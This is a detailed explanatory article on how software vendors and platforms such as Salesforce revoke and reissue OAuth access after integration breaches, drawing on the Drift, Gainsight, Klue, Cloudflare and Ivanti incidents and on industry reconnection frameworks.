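# Reinstating a compromised integration and reissuing customer access grants

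## What mass revocation removes and what has to be rebuilt

Reinstating a compromised integration means reconnecting business software to the services whose data it uses, after an intruder has stolen the credentials that connected them. A company that keeps its customer records in Salesforce may let a dozen outside products read and change those records, such as a tool that plans sales calls, another that tracks renewals, and a chat agent on its website. The maker of each product stores a separate credential for every company it serves, so an intruder who gets into that maker's servers can collect hundreds of credentials at once. The usual response is to cancel all of them, including those of companies the intruder never touched. Mass revocation shuts the intruder out, but it also disconnects every customer, and nobody can restore the cancelled credentials.

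Each such connection involves three parties. The platform, such as Salesforce or Google Workspace, holds the data and issues the credentials. The vendor's integration connects to the platform on the customer's behalf. The customer is the organisation that uses both the platform and the integration and authorises the connection.

### How a customer authorises an integration

Most of these connections use OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one program act on data in another without learning the owner's password. Before OAuth, customers who wanted a sales tool to read their database gave the tool a password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems this caused. The tool had to store the password, typically in clear text, and gained far more access than it needed. Customers could revoke one tool's access only by changing the password, which also cut off every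 other tool that used it.

OAuth replaces the password with a chain of narrower credentials. The first are issued when the vendor registers its application with the platform, before any customer connects. The vendor supplies a name and a return address, which is the web page the platform will later send people back to. In return, it receives client credentials, which consist of a public identifier and a secret that the application uses to prove its identity. Salesforce calls an application registered this way a connected app, and calls the two credentials the consumer key and the consumer secret. One pair normally serves all of the vendor's customers.

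When a company buys the sales tool, its administrator clicks a button to connect it to Salesforce. The tool sends the administrator's browser to Salesforce with the identifier, the return address and a list of scopes, which are named permissions such as reading contacts. The administrator logs in on Salesforce's site, where the vendor can't see the login, and then sees a consent screen. In Salesforce's training exercise for developers, *Implement the OAuth 2.0 Web Server Flow*, the last manual step is clicking "Allow". That click creates the grant, which is the customer's recorded permission for the tool to act on its data within those scopes.

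Salesforce then sends the browser back to the vendor with an authorisation code. The code works only once, and Hardt recommended that it expire within ten minutes. The vendor's server must present it together with the client secret. In exchange, Salesforce issues an access token and, if its policy allows, a refresh token.

The vendor's server attaches the access token to every request for data, and the platform checks the token and its scopes before it answers. Access tokens tend to expire quickly, after an hour in Hardt's examples. To keep the connection working, the vendor's server sends the refresh token and the client secret to the part of the platform that issues tokens, and gets a new access token without the customer doing anything. A sales tool can therefore synchronise records every night for years after a customer approves it with one click. This lasting access also makes refresh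 tokens valuable to thieves. According to *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, from the internet standards body IETF, a refresh token represents the full scope of access that the customer granted, and an attacker who replays one successfully can use it to get access tokens.

### Three thefts

In August 2025, an intruder used stolen OAuth tokens to copy Salesforce records and search them for passwords and cloud keys (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The tokens came from Drift, an AI chat agent that the sales-software company Salesloft supplies for its customers' websites. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, and Salesforce later disabled Drift's connection to Salesforce. Google cut Drift off from Google Workspace after finding that the intruder also held tokens for Drift's email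 product.

Gainsight makes software for managing and renewing customer accounts. In November 2025 an intruder used old OAuth tokens belonging to Gainsight to query its customers' Salesforce environments. Salesforce revoked every active token for the integration, and Zendesk, Gong and HubSpot disabled their Gainsight connectors as a precaution, according to Recorded Future's *The Salesforce-Gainsight Security Incident*.

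Klue sells competitor intelligence to sales teams. On 11 June 2026 an intruder planted code in its integration service to collect customers' access and refresh tokens, then copied contacts, support cases and business reports in bulk from Salesforce. FINRA, the self-regulator of American brokers, reports in its *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) that Salesforce and Gong disabled the Klue integration and Klue switched off several others.

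### Four separate switches

"Cutting the connection" can mean any of four things, and in all three cases the companies did more than one of them.

| Switch | Who can turn it off | What stops | What is still missing once it is back on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Vendor, customer or platform | Requests and renewals that use those tokens | Nobody can turn them back on; each customer has to authorise the integration again |
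| Client credentials | Vendor or platform | The exchange of codes and refresh tokens for access tokens | A new secret proves who the vendor is but carries no customer's permission |
| Permission to connect | Customer, for its own organisation; platform, for everyone | Current sessions and new authorisations | Valid tokens and a valid client secret |
| Marketplace listing | Platform | New installations from the marketplace | All of the above |

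Tokens are the only item here that a platform cannot restore centrally, because each one represents a decision by someone at a customer. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, specified that a revoked token stops working immediately and permanently, but left it to the platform's policy whether the underlying grant is also removed. They also noted that revoking a refresh token may not stop self-contained access tokens, which carry the permission themselves, so the server holding the data can check them without consulting the service that issued them. Unless the platform has built a separate channel for passing on revocations, that server accepts these tokens until they expire.

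Revoking tokens also doesn't stop the application from obtaining new ones. In its first notice about Drift, published in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, Salesloft said it had revoked the connections to Salesforce and asked administrators to click Disconnect, then Connect Account, and authorise Drift again. Mandiant, which Salesloft hired to investigate, had not yet started work, and it later dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September 2025. Administrators who followed the August instructions therefore gave a new token to a vendor whose intrusion was not yet over. They could no longer do so once Salesforce disabled the integration.

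Changing the client credentials is the fastest of the four for a vendor with thousands of customers. A platform accepts a refresh token only from the application to which it issued it, so a thief also needs the client secret, and an intruder inside the vendor's servers may well have both. Changing the secret stops the thief from renewing access with any of the stolen refresh tokens. Hardt gave this as a reason for having client credentials, because replacing one set is much quicker than revoking every refresh token. However, the standard does not require a client secret with an ordinary request for data, so an access token the thief already has may work until it expires or the platform revokes it.

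Klue changed its OAuth credentials on the morning of 12 June 2026, the day Salesforce warned it of suspicious activity, according to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026). Salesforce still disabled the connection, a decision that was its own to make and on which Klue's new credentials had no bearing. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2026), posted on 17 June, told customers that no organisation could connect through Klue's app "until further notice".

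Individual customers have a smaller version of the same control. Salesforce's *Manage Current OAuth Connected App Sessions*, from an older edition of its documentation, describes separate buttons for revoking an app's sessions, blocking the app and uninstalling it. Revoking ends the current sessions. Blocking also prevents new ones until an administrator clicks Unblock. Uninstalling is the weakest of the three, because it removes the customer's own restrictions on the app but leaves the app in place, according to Salesforce's *Uninstall a Third-Party Connected App*. Salesforce has since tightened the default. From September 2025 most users cannot open an app that their organisation has not installed, but people who had already authorised one can mostly keep using it, according to Salesforce's *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* (2025). A customer who blocked an app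 during an incident must also unblock it, because the platform's decision to readmit the vendor does not lift the customer's block.

The marketplace listing, which lets new customers find and install a product, matters least to existing users. Salesforce took Drift and Gainsight off AppExchange, its online store for add-on software. Salesforce Ben's *Another OAuth Hack* observed that on 18 June 2026 the link from Klue's website to its AppExchange page led to a "page not found" notice. Restoring a listing is a visible sign of the platform's confidence, but it doesn't reconnect any customers.

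After a platform lifts its block, a vendor with a new client secret still can't access a customer's data until someone at that customer goes through the consent screen again. Many people may have to do this if staff had connected their own accounts as well as the integration user (the single account through which an integration acts for the whole organisation). Identifying them can be hard. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce professionals, quoted a critic who complained that when Salesforce deleted Gainsight's tokens, it also deleted the records showing customers which of their users had granted access.

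### Keys that customers made by hand

All four switches depend on the vendor's application having its own identity on the platform. Many products also offer a simpler connection method. An administrator generates an API key, in effect a long password for programs, in the platform's settings and pastes it into the vendor's product. No consent screen appears, and the platform has no registered application to block and no client secret to change. The platform may not know which of its customers' keys the compromised vendor held. Even if the vendor deletes its copy of a key, the thief's copy keeps working until the customer cancels the key.

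When Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September 2025, it had already changed all the client keys it managed centrally, which by Clari/Salesloft's account invalidated the affected OAuth tokens. Customers who had connected Drift to other products by API key had to revoke those keys themselves, inside each product. An earlier notice had told these customers to revoke the old key and reconnect with a new one, but by September Salesloft was asking them only to revoke the old key.

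The same division exists when a customer does the revoking. Buildkite is a service for building and testing software, and its *Revoke OAuth access for your organization* describes a control that lets an administrator cancel an organisation's OAuth access and refresh tokens in one action. The control does not revoke personal API tokens, browser sessions, agent tokens or any OAuth tokens that Buildkite issued without a refresh token, so some outside programs may still have access afterwards.

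Revoking the integration also doesn't invalidate the credentials inside the stolen records. Employees and customers type passwords and cloud keys into support cases, and Larsen and colleagues concluded that the Drift intruder mainly wanted to steal these credentials. Each one belongs to some other system, and its owner has to find it and replace it there.

### What each party can see, and how soon each wants to reconnect

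After a theft, an outside investigator joins the platform, the vendor and the customer, and none of the four can see everything that happened. In the Gainsight case, Salesforce saw requests that carried Gainsight's tokens but did not come from Gainsight's network addresses. Gainsight saw none of these requests because the intruder sent them directly to Salesforce. Prem Parameswaran, Gainsight's chief technology officer, wrote that the investigators Mandiant and CrowdStrike had unrestricted access to the company's systems, backups and logs. The logs went back one year, but the 285 tokens that a self-described intruder emailed to Mandiant dated from October 2017 to August 2023. The investigators never established where the set had leaked.

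TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* relayed a claim by the thieves, an extortion group called ShinyHunters, that they had broken into Gainsight with secrets stolen through Drift. This claim is hard to reconcile with the age of the tokens. Only about 23% of them still existed in Gainsight's systems by late November 2025, and Parameswaran reported that the full set was in neither the live systems nor the backups, so anyone who broke in after August 2025 would have had no obvious place to find the full set.

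Customers usually know the least about a breach. According to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026), Klue sent a general alert on 13 June 2026 that did not identify the affected companies, and three days later extortion emails began to reach staff at Huntress, a security company that used Klue. Drift's customers could read their own Salesforce logs but had to open a support case with Salesforce to get the exact queries the intruder had run. Customers do control their own settings. Thieves tried to use the stolen Drift tokens to get into the customer database of Okta, an identity-management company, but failed. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) credits controls Okta already had in place, including limits on the network addresses from which a program may connect.

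The vendor has the most to lose from a slow return. While Salesforce kept Salesloft's main sales product disconnected, Salesloft users could still send emails and make calls, but none of that activity reached Salesforce. Record changes stopped syncing in either direction, and the forecasting pages were stale or unavailable. Gainsight's *Supporting Our Customers and Community* (2025) describes a team the company set up to help customers keep working without the connection. The outage also affects customers, but their data is at risk if the connection returns too soon. A customer's sales and security departments may well disagree about which risk is worse.

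A platform gains much less from reinstating a vendor quickly. It shares the blame if the vendor leaks tokens again, and Salesforce took care to say in its statements on both Gainsight and Klue that the problem did not come from a vulnerability in its own platform. Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main product as a precaution, even though Salesloft reported no malicious activity there. But a platform cannot delay reinstatement indefinitely, because the customers waiting for the vendor are its customers too.

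The investigator's position is more awkward because the vendor hires the firm and wants a clean finding soon, while the firm's reputation depends on the finding being right. CrowdStrike finished its work for Klue in under three weeks. Mandiant's investigation of Drift ended on 30 September 2025, two weeks after Salesloft had put the chat agent back online. Mandiant is also part of Google, one of the platforms that had cut Drift off.

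## Evidence that the vendor's environment is clean

If a vendor reconnects while the intruder is still inside its systems, the intruder can steal the new tokens as easily as the old ones. Before anyone issues new credentials, investigators need to examine the vendor's servers, accounts, source code and build pipeline, the automated process that turns source code into a running program. The table lists eight things they should establish. The published findings for Drift, Gainsight and Klue each leave at least one of these open.

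| Criterion | Evidence that would meet it | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point known | The date of first entry, the credential or flaw the intruder used, and where it came from | The earliest trace may only be the earliest that survives |
| Full extent known | A list of the systems, accounts and customers the intruder reached, checked against the platform's logs | First lists are often too short |
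| Intruder removed | No unexplained accounts, sessions or programs remain, and no new activity follows | An intruder who is waiting produces no new activity |
| Every exposed credential replaced | An inventory of credentials with the date each one changed | The inventory omits credentials that staff have forgotten |
| Code and build pipeline checked | A review of every change since first entry | Reviewers may start from a version the intruder had already altered |
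| Systems restored from a trusted source | Servers rebuilt from copies older than the intrusion | A wrong entry date makes an infected copy look safe |
| Logs cover the whole intrusion | Records from before first entry onwards, kept where the intruder could not change them | Logs may cover the right dates and omit the actions that matter |
| New monitoring in place | Alerts that the vendor has tested against the intruder's methods | Monitoring shows nothing about the time before the vendor installed it |

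### How the intruder got in

A vendor that knows how an intruder got in can close that route. The intruder at Klue used a personal access token for GitHub, where Klue keeps its source code. Such a token replaces a developer's password and lets a program act as that developer. The intruder used it to plant the code that stole the customers' tokens. According to Klue, CrowdStrike could not establish how the intruder had obtained the GitHub token.

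This gap matters because the token may have leaked from somewhere that held other secrets too, such as a developer's laptop, which usually holds saved passwords and login sessions. Klue has since banned personal access tokens throughout its GitHub organisation and moved its automated work to other authentication methods, including credentials that expire quickly. The ban makes any other stolen token of this kind useless, wherever it leaked from, but it doesn't disable other kinds of secret that may have leaked from the same place.

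Salesloft has published more about how the intruder got into Drift. Between March and June 2025, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are scripts that GitHub runs automatically. The intruder then got into Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud account and took the customers' tokens. In September, CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder entered either account.

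Mandiant's final summary, which Clari/Salesloft published after the investigation closed, suggests how the intruder got into the AWS account. The intruder used GitHub personal access tokens to look for secrets and copied some from environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts. Developers often keep cloud keys there. The summary gives no origin for the GitHub tokens, so the start of Drift's timeline has the same gap as Klue's. As a remedy, Salesloft stopped using personal access tokens for access, as Klue did.

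### How far the intruder got

Early estimates of the damage were too low in two of the three cases. Google Cloud at first repeated Salesloft's assessment that the Drift thefts affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August 2025, Google announced that the intruder had compromised other integrations. A customer who had connected Drift only to its email system would have been falsely reassured for about a week.

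In the Gainsight case, Salesforce initially named three affected customers and sent a longer list two days later. On 21 November, Gainsight's archived *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQs* (Krempges, 2025) advised customers to review the last four weeks of their Salesforce data, which reached back to 24 October. But the intruder had already tested about 250 of the tokens in bulk on 22 October, according to Gainsight's *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks*, and Salesforce dated the first reconnaissance to 23 October. A customer who reviewed only those four weeks would have missed the first signs.

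The two companies also give different dates for the main thefts. The Hacker News (2025) reported Salesforce's finding that further reconnaissance and unauthorised access began on 8 November. Gainsight says the tokens were used between 16 and 19 November. Salesforce received the requests and Gainsight did not, so the earlier date is safer for a customer searching its own records.

Lists of indicators of compromise, the addresses and software signatures that mark an intruder's activity, grew in the same way. A customer asked Gainsight why Salesforce's list lacked 16 of the network addresses on Gainsight's. A Gainsight employee replied that the company had done its own analysis and found more. Krempges's later *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQs* shows that the list had grown again by 1 December. A customer who had searched its logs only once, in November, and found no match would have needed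 to search again.

Indicators have another weakness, which is that an intruder can easily change addresses. When CrowdStrike searched five other Gainsight products, it found no connections from the known addresses, but it also read the logs of three cloud services and traced the technical links between the products. According to Gainsight, CrowdStrike found one link to the main product, an automated job whose keys gave read-only access to a single storage area. That limit is stronger evidence than the absence of known addresses, because it would have restricted even an intruder using an unknown address.

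### Whether the intruder has gone

Salesloft published a fuller notice about Drift after the revocation of 20 August 2025, writing that it saw no evidence of ongoing malicious activity. Workday, an affected customer, dates that notice to 26 August. Mandiant dates the end of the intrusion to 5 September, the day Salesloft took Drift offline, which was 16 days after the revocation and ten days after the notice.

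Salesloft has not published what the intruder did in those 16 days. *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026), an analysis from the security company Darktrace, reports that the intruder created at least one new user account in early September, apparently to keep a way back in. Foulger credits the finding to the Salesloft and Mandiant investigations, but Salesloft's own statements mention only the guest user that the intruder added to GitHub between March and June. The September account is plausible and would explain the end date, but Salesloft or Mandiant still needs to confirm it.

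In November 2023, an intruder at Cloudflare, which runs a network that protects and speeds up websites, prepared several separate ways in. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, describes the intrusion almost minute by minute. The intruder started with a stolen service account, which is an account for a program rather than a person. Two days after the first probes, the intruder used it to create what looked like an ordinary employee's account in Cloudflare's Atlassian software, where staff keep internal documents and bug reports. Revoking tokens would not have removed this new account, because it had its own login. The intruder later installed Sliver, a program for controlling a computer remotely.

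Cloudflare's security team received an alert at 16:00 on 23 November and disabled the stolen service account 35 minutes later. The team took another 48 minutes to find and disable the invented employee's account, and Sliver stayed on the server until the next day. If the team had disabled only the account that set off the alert, the intruder would have had two other ways in. To show that an intruder has gone, an investigator should therefore be able to list and explain every account, permission and program that appeared after the first entry.

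A quiet period is weaker evidence, because an intruder may still have access. Cloudflare's intruder did almost nothing between 17 and 20 November except, apparently, check briefly that the access still worked. Salesloft's account gives no dated events between the end of the GitHub access in June 2025 and the start of the thefts on 8 August. On 6 September, one day after the last activity that Mandiant recorded, Salesloft announced that the findings supported the conclusion that the incident was contained. That conclusion may have been correct, since Drift was offline by then, but one day without recorded activity was not enough to establish it.

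### Which credentials the vendor has replaced

An intruder got into Cloudflare using credentials stolen in the October 2023 breach of Okta, an identity-management company. Cloudflare had tried to replace all the stolen credentials but missed four out of thousands, one access token and three service accounts, because staff believed they were unused. The token gave remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian system, and one of the accounts had administrator rights there. The intruder began trying the credentials on 14 November, 27 days after the Okta breach. Cybersecurity Dive noted that Cloudflare had already declared the earlier attack contained.

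Believing that a credential is unused is a reason to cancel it first, and staff had this backwards. Replacing a credential breaks any program that depends on it until someone updates that program. If nothing depends on the credential, its owner can cancel it without disrupting anything, and if that belief is wrong, a program will soon break and reveal the mistake.

The intruder used the four credentials to read 202 internal wiki pages and 36 tickets, including tickets about replacing secrets and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. They also collected 76 code repositories on the Atlassian server. Cloudflare could not confirm whether these had been copied out of its network, so it treated them as stolen. It then replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems and kept much of its technical staff on the work until 5 January.

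A company can also miss credentials because it doesn't yet know what happened. When an extortion group attacked Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, the company confirmed the compromise at 17:39 on 16 May. Within two hours it had suspended or replaced all the affected credentials it knew of, and that evening it sensibly began replacing everything else. It did not identify the root cause until the following afternoon, and it completed its list of affected secrets an hour after that. A vendor that announces on the first day that it has replaced "all affected credentials" can only mean the ones it has found so far.

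Some of this work continued at Gainsight after the reconnection. On 4 December 2025 the company switched off connections to Amazon's S3 storage for customers whose keys dated from before January 2025. Salesforce let customers begin reconnecting on 10 December. On 20 January 2026 Gainsight was telling some customers to replace their keys for other services, such as BigQuery and ServiceNow, or lose those connections from 13 February. It planned to replace the keys for five more services itself on 17 February.

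Gainsight called this preventive, and nobody has reported a theft through any of those keys. However, Gainsight had decided to proceed as if the Salesforce tokens had leaked from its own systems. If they had, an intruder might also have reached the other stored keys, and old ones could have been at risk for two years or more. On that assumption, the keys should have been replaced before December.

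The most serious claim about a missed credential comes from ShinyHunters, which said, according to TechRadar, that secrets stolen through Drift let it into Gainsight. Gainsight instead believes that someone obtained the Salesforce tokens around August 2023, two years before the Drift thefts, either from Gainsight itself or from systems outside its control.

In both incidents, some of the requests to Salesforce came from a program that identified itself as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0". This suggests a shared tool and perhaps the same people, but anyone can give a program that name, and Salesloft had published it in its list of indicators in August. The shared name also doesn't show where the tokens came from. On either account, the Gainsight thefts depended on tokens at least two years old that nobody had cancelled.

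### Whether the code is safe

New credentials do not protect customers if the program that receives them is sending copies to the intruder. If Klue had left the planted code in place and asked customers to reauthorise the integration, the intruder would have received a complete new set of tokens.

Finding planted code requires reviewing every change made since the intruder first entered, including changes to the scripts that build and publish the software. Twenty-three hours after confirming its compromise, Grafana Labs had identified and reversed all code changes made through accounts associated with the intruder. An hour later, it had identified every malicious run of its automated workflows. Workflow runs need a separate check because a workflow can copy secrets out without changing the source code.

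A conventional security review of the code does not establish whether the intruder planted code, because it looks for mistakes by the company's own programmers and planted code may contain none. Mandiant's work on Drift included a search for code vulnerabilities and a review of the build workflows. The published list of that work does not include a comparison of Drift's code with a version from before 22 March. That would be the most direct check, since the intruder spent months in the GitHub account.

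Klue now also allows only approved ready-made steps to run in its pipeline and monitors the pipeline's network connections. These controls would make a similar attack harder, but they don't show whether code that was already there when Klue introduced them is clean.

### What the logs can show

Gainsight told customers in November 2025 that its own logs would not be "materially useful" for analysing the suspicious activity, and that Salesforce's logs were the authoritative source. This was right for customers who wanted to know whether someone had taken their data, because the intruder's requests had never passed through Gainsight. CyberScoop reported that revoking the tokens did not delete any logs, so customers could still read Salesforce's logs afterward.

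Salesforce's logs can't show whether Gainsight's environment is clean, because they record what someone did with a token after stealing it. Only Gainsight's own records could show how the thief got the token and whether anyone is still inside Gainsight's systems. Those records covered just one year, and the tokens were older than that.

Logs that cover the right dates can still have gaps. Gainsight's *Mandiant Investigation Summary* (2025) reports that Mandiant searched Gainsight's logs and found no evidence of an active intruder. It also lists logging that Gainsight improved during the response, including audit records for its Amazon Redshift databases. If some of those databases kept no audit records before November 2025, Mandiant had no earlier records from them to search. Klue also expanded its audit logging for GitHub and Google Cloud after the theft.

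An intruder may also remove traces. Foulger describes intrusions into the Salesforce environments of two Drift customers. In both, the intruder started a bulk export and then sent a request to delete the job, in one case within a minute of logging in. Darktrace had recorded the requests separately, so the deletion did not hide them. A vendor can get the same protection by copying its logs, as they arrive, to a system that its ordinary administrators cannot alter.

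An intruder's program may be visible in a device's memory even if it never wrote anything to a log. In a later directive about Cisco network devices, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, told federal agencies how to collect core dumps, which are copies of a device's memory. A vendor has to make such copies before it restarts or deletes a server, and it usually wants to do both quickly.

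New monitoring is useful mainly for catching an intruder who comes back. Gainsight and Klue badly needed it, because in both cases Salesforce noticed the activity and told the vendor. Gainsight added alerts for several methods associated with these thefts, such as using its AWS keys through Tor, a network that hides a user's IP address. Klue installed CrowdStrike's monitoring software, and CrowdStrike now watches Klue's systems. Alerts built around the last attack may miss a different one, but each month without suspicious activity under good monitoring adds some evidence that the intruder has left.

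### What a search that finds nothing proves

"No evidence of an intruder" can be very reassuring or almost worthless, depending on how likely the search was to find one. Let *r* be the chance, before the search, that an intruder still has access, and *d* the chance that the search would detect that intruder. Assume that the search never raises a false alarm.

The search can find nothing for two reasons. Either there is no intruder, which has a chance of 1 − *r*, or there is one and the search misses it, which has a chance of *r*(1 − *d*). Together these come to 1 − *rd*. The chance that an intruder remains after a search that found nothing is therefore:

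*r*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *rd*)

Suppose that 20 out of 100 vendors in this position still have an intruder (*r* = 0.2). This number and the ones that follow are only illustrations, since nobody has measured them for any of these companies. If the search finds 80% of intruders (*d* = 0.8), it finds 16 and misses 4. That leaves 84 vendors with a clean result, of whom 4, or about 5%, still have an intruder. If *d* is only 0.4, the search finds 8 and misses 12, so 12 of the 92 vendors with a clean result, or about 13%, still have an intruder.

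Having a second firm search the same logs reduces the remaining chance only slightly. *d* is the chance that the logs contain any trace of the intruder, multiplied by the chance that the investigator recognises it. If the logs contain a trace half the time and the investigator recognises four traces out of five, *d* is 0.5 × 0.8, or the 0.4 used above. A second firm can improve only the recognition. Even if it recognises every trace, *d* rises only to 0.5 and the remaining chance falls from 13% to 11%, which is the lowest that any search of those logs can bring it.

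A second search helps more if it examines different evidence. Suppose the second firm examines memory and disks instead of the logs, and also has a 0.4 chance of detecting an intruder, regardless of what the first firm missed. It would find about 5 of the 12 remaining intruders, and a vendor that passed both searches would have about an 8% chance of still having an intruder. In practice the two firms' chances of detection are rarely independent, since an intruder who is careful about logs is probably careful about disks too.

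Gainsight's logs begin in late 2024, so if someone copied the tokens in 2023, the logs contain no trace of it. In the formula, *d* is then zero, and Mandiant's failure to find evidence that the tokens had come from Gainsight doesn't make it any less likely. Gainsight was right to assume they had. The same logs are much better evidence about whether an intruder was active in November 2025.

CrowdStrike's own assessment at Cloudflare found nothing that Cloudflare's team had missed, which is good evidence that the team had read its records well. But Prince and colleagues explained that they did their large clean-up in case they had overlooked something in the log files. Replacing credentials and rebuilding machines reduces *r* directly, because it can remove an intruder whom nobody has found.

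### A stricter standard for returning to service

CISA imposed this approach on American federal agencies in 2024. The products concerned were Connect Secure and Policy Secure from the software company Ivanti, which control who may enter an organisation's network. Intruders were using flaws in them to steal credentials and plant programs. On 31 January, CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1* (2024) gave agencies until 2 February to disconnect every one of these devices. To put a device back into service, an agency had to carry out these steps, whether or not it had found any sign of an intruder:

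1. Export the device's settings.
2. Reset the device to its factory state.
3. Rebuild it with a supported version of Ivanti's software.
4. Import the settings again.
5. Revoke and reissue every connected or exposed certificate, key and password.

Agencies also had to assume that intruders had compromised the network accounts associated with the devices. By 1 March they had to reset the passwords of accounts on their own networks twice, cancel the tickets those networks issue after a login, and then revoke the tokens of linked cloud accounts. CISA's *Supplemental Direction V2*, issued on 9 February, required agencies to install later security fixes for the returned devices within 48 hours of release.

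CISA did not accept a clean scan in place of these steps. Ivanti supplied an integrity checker to detect changes to a device's files, but the checker had missed real compromises in several investigations, according to CISA's *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure and Policy Secure*. CISA had found that *d* in the formula was lower than agencies believed, so it told them to act on *r*.

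Even the reset may not have been enough. CISA found in its laboratory that an intruder might keep complete control of a device through a factory reset, and it told agencies to assume that a sophisticated intruder could do this and then lie dormant. Ivanti replied that nobody had observed an intruder succeed in this way and that the laboratory technique did not work in live environments. Both may be right, since CISA had shown only that the technique was possible. Still, an intruder could have succeeded without being observed, as the checker had already missed real intrusions. For devices that run as virtual machines, Ivanti itself advised customers who had not yet reset them to install a new build instead.

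Cloud vendors have already faced these conditions for their own equipment. *Supplemental Direction v2* (2024) from FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use, states that the directive also covers cloud providers holding federal information. Applying the same conditions to a vendor's whole product is harder, although the rebuilding may be easier. Most cloud products run on virtual servers that software creates from a stored template, so engineers can delete and replace them all without touching hardware. Cloudflare, which runs physical machines, reimaged and restarted every one in its global network. None of the published summaries for Drift, Gainsight or Klue mentions a rebuild on that scale. Klue reports that it disabled the affected containers, the small packaged environments in which its integration service ran.

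The main difficulty is finding a trusted source to rebuild from. An agency can get fresh software from Ivanti that the agency's intruder has not touched. A cloud vendor writes its own software, and at Salesloft and Klue the intruder had access to the GitHub account that held it. Klue could return to code from before 11 June if the intruder had not used the stolen token earlier. Drift's last safe copy would be from before 22 March, so engineers would have to recheck or abandon more than five months of their own work.

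A vendor also can't return its database to a factory state, because the database holds customer records that the product needs. An AI agent's stored memory raises the same problem. An intruder may also have changed the permissions in the vendor's cloud account. The vendor could move everything to a new account, but this would be slow, and Mandiant's summary for Drift lists a review of access roles and policies instead. CISA's procedure has a similar weak point, because an agency that exports a harmful setting before the reset may restore it when importing its settings afterward.

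Reissuing keys is the condition a vendor can meet soonest for its own credentials, but it is the hardest to complete because only customers can cancel the keys they created in other services. Klue reissued its own credentials on the morning of Salesforce's warning. CISA could give agencies a legal deadline, whereas Gainsight could force customers to act only by no longer using the old keys, and it postponed that step from 19 January to 13 February.

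## Forensic attestation and the decision to reconnect

A vendor that has cleaned its systems still has to convince the companies that cut it off that reconnecting is safe. They cannot search its servers, so they have to judge from documents and conversations. SIFMA's *Financial Services Sector Reconnection Framework* (2025) sets out a procedure for this in the financial industry. SIFMA, a trade association for American brokers, investment banks and asset managers, wrote the current version with the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (FSSCC), an industry body that works with the US government to protect the sector. In July 2026 the G7 Cyber Expert Group, a group of financial authorities from the G7 countries, adapted the text in its *Reconnection Framework Best Practice Technical Annex* (2026).

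Both texts are voluntary. SIFMA leaves the decision to reconnect to each firm, and the G7 group states that its annex sets no guidance or regulatory expectations. Both were written for finance, where connections carry payments and trades, and neither covers OAuth tokens or customer grants. The cases in this reference did not follow them step by step. SIFMA (2025) published its current version on 16 December, six days after Salesforce let Gainsight's customers begin reconnecting.

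Each text describes a compromised company and a client that decides whether to reconnect to it. With a software integration, the platform must first decide for everyone, and then each customer must decide for itself.

### The five phases

The first phase, *assess*, ends when the compromised company understands the attack well enough to limit further damage and begin repairs, and has contacted the affected clients. SIFMA lists the minimum the company should tell those clients, including when the incident happened, how it was discovered, what data the intruder took and what work remains. Klue had not finished this phase on 13 June 2026, when it sent a general alert that did not identify the affected companies.

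In the second phase, *remediate*, the company returns its networks to a known, trusted state and must be able to demonstrate the integrity of its software, libraries and data. SIFMA's list of tasks begins with taking all affected systems offline, which Salesloft did with Drift 16 days after the first tokens were revoked.

In the third phase, *assure*, the company gives clients enough confidence to act. It keeps them informed throughout the incident and finishes with a signed attestation that it is ready to return. In the fourth phase, *reconnect*, the company first connects to a few selected clients and exchanges test data with them, then adds the rest and builds up to normal activity under closer monitoring. The last phase, *recover*, ends when services are fully restored and clients have removed their remaining barriers. For a Salesforce customer, these would include its own block on the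 vendor's app.

The phases can overlap, and a client may ask for further assurance after reconnection has begun. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Reconnection Framework Best Practice*, the earlier paper that the annex supplements, describes a loop between the third and fourth phases.

The annex keeps all five phases and most of SIFMA's wording. It labels disconnection "Phase 0", a step SIFMA covered but did not number. It also weakens many of the instructions. For example, SIFMA writes that the company should have shared its indicators of compromise with affected clients, and the annex changes "should" to "may".

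SIFMA's attestation states that the company is ready for normal operations, but the G7 Cyber Expert Group also allows an attestation that it is in a "degraded but safe" state. Without this option, an officer whose product is only partly ready has to delay the attestation or overstate the product's readiness. Drift returned in roughly such a state, restoring chat and reporting first and many of its integrations later. The group's annex also suggests that clients' procedures include "effective challenge", meaning that clients should question the attestation before accepting it, but it does not describe how.

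### What an attestation should contain

SIFMA defines an attestation as a record of the steps a company has taken to identify, contain and remedy an incident, based on an analysis of its root cause. A forensic report is a fuller document that an outside firm writes or endorses. It covers every aspect of containment, repair and restoration, along with the security improvements made or planned.

Between them, SIFMA and the G7 Cyber Expert Group recommend that an attestation include:

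- a timeline of the attack, with the method and point of entry
- the effects on services, data, servers and suppliers
- a statement that the intruder has gone and that containment worked, with evidence
- the results of integrity tests on systems, backups and networks
- confirmation that the company has shared its indicators of compromise
- every task that remains unfinished
- planned improvements, with dates where possible

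The list of unfinished tasks may be the most useful part of an attestation for a customer. When Salesforce readmitted Gainsight in December 2025, some customers had not yet replaced their keys for other services. An attestation written then should have named those services, so that customers could cancel the keys themselves or knowingly accept the risk.

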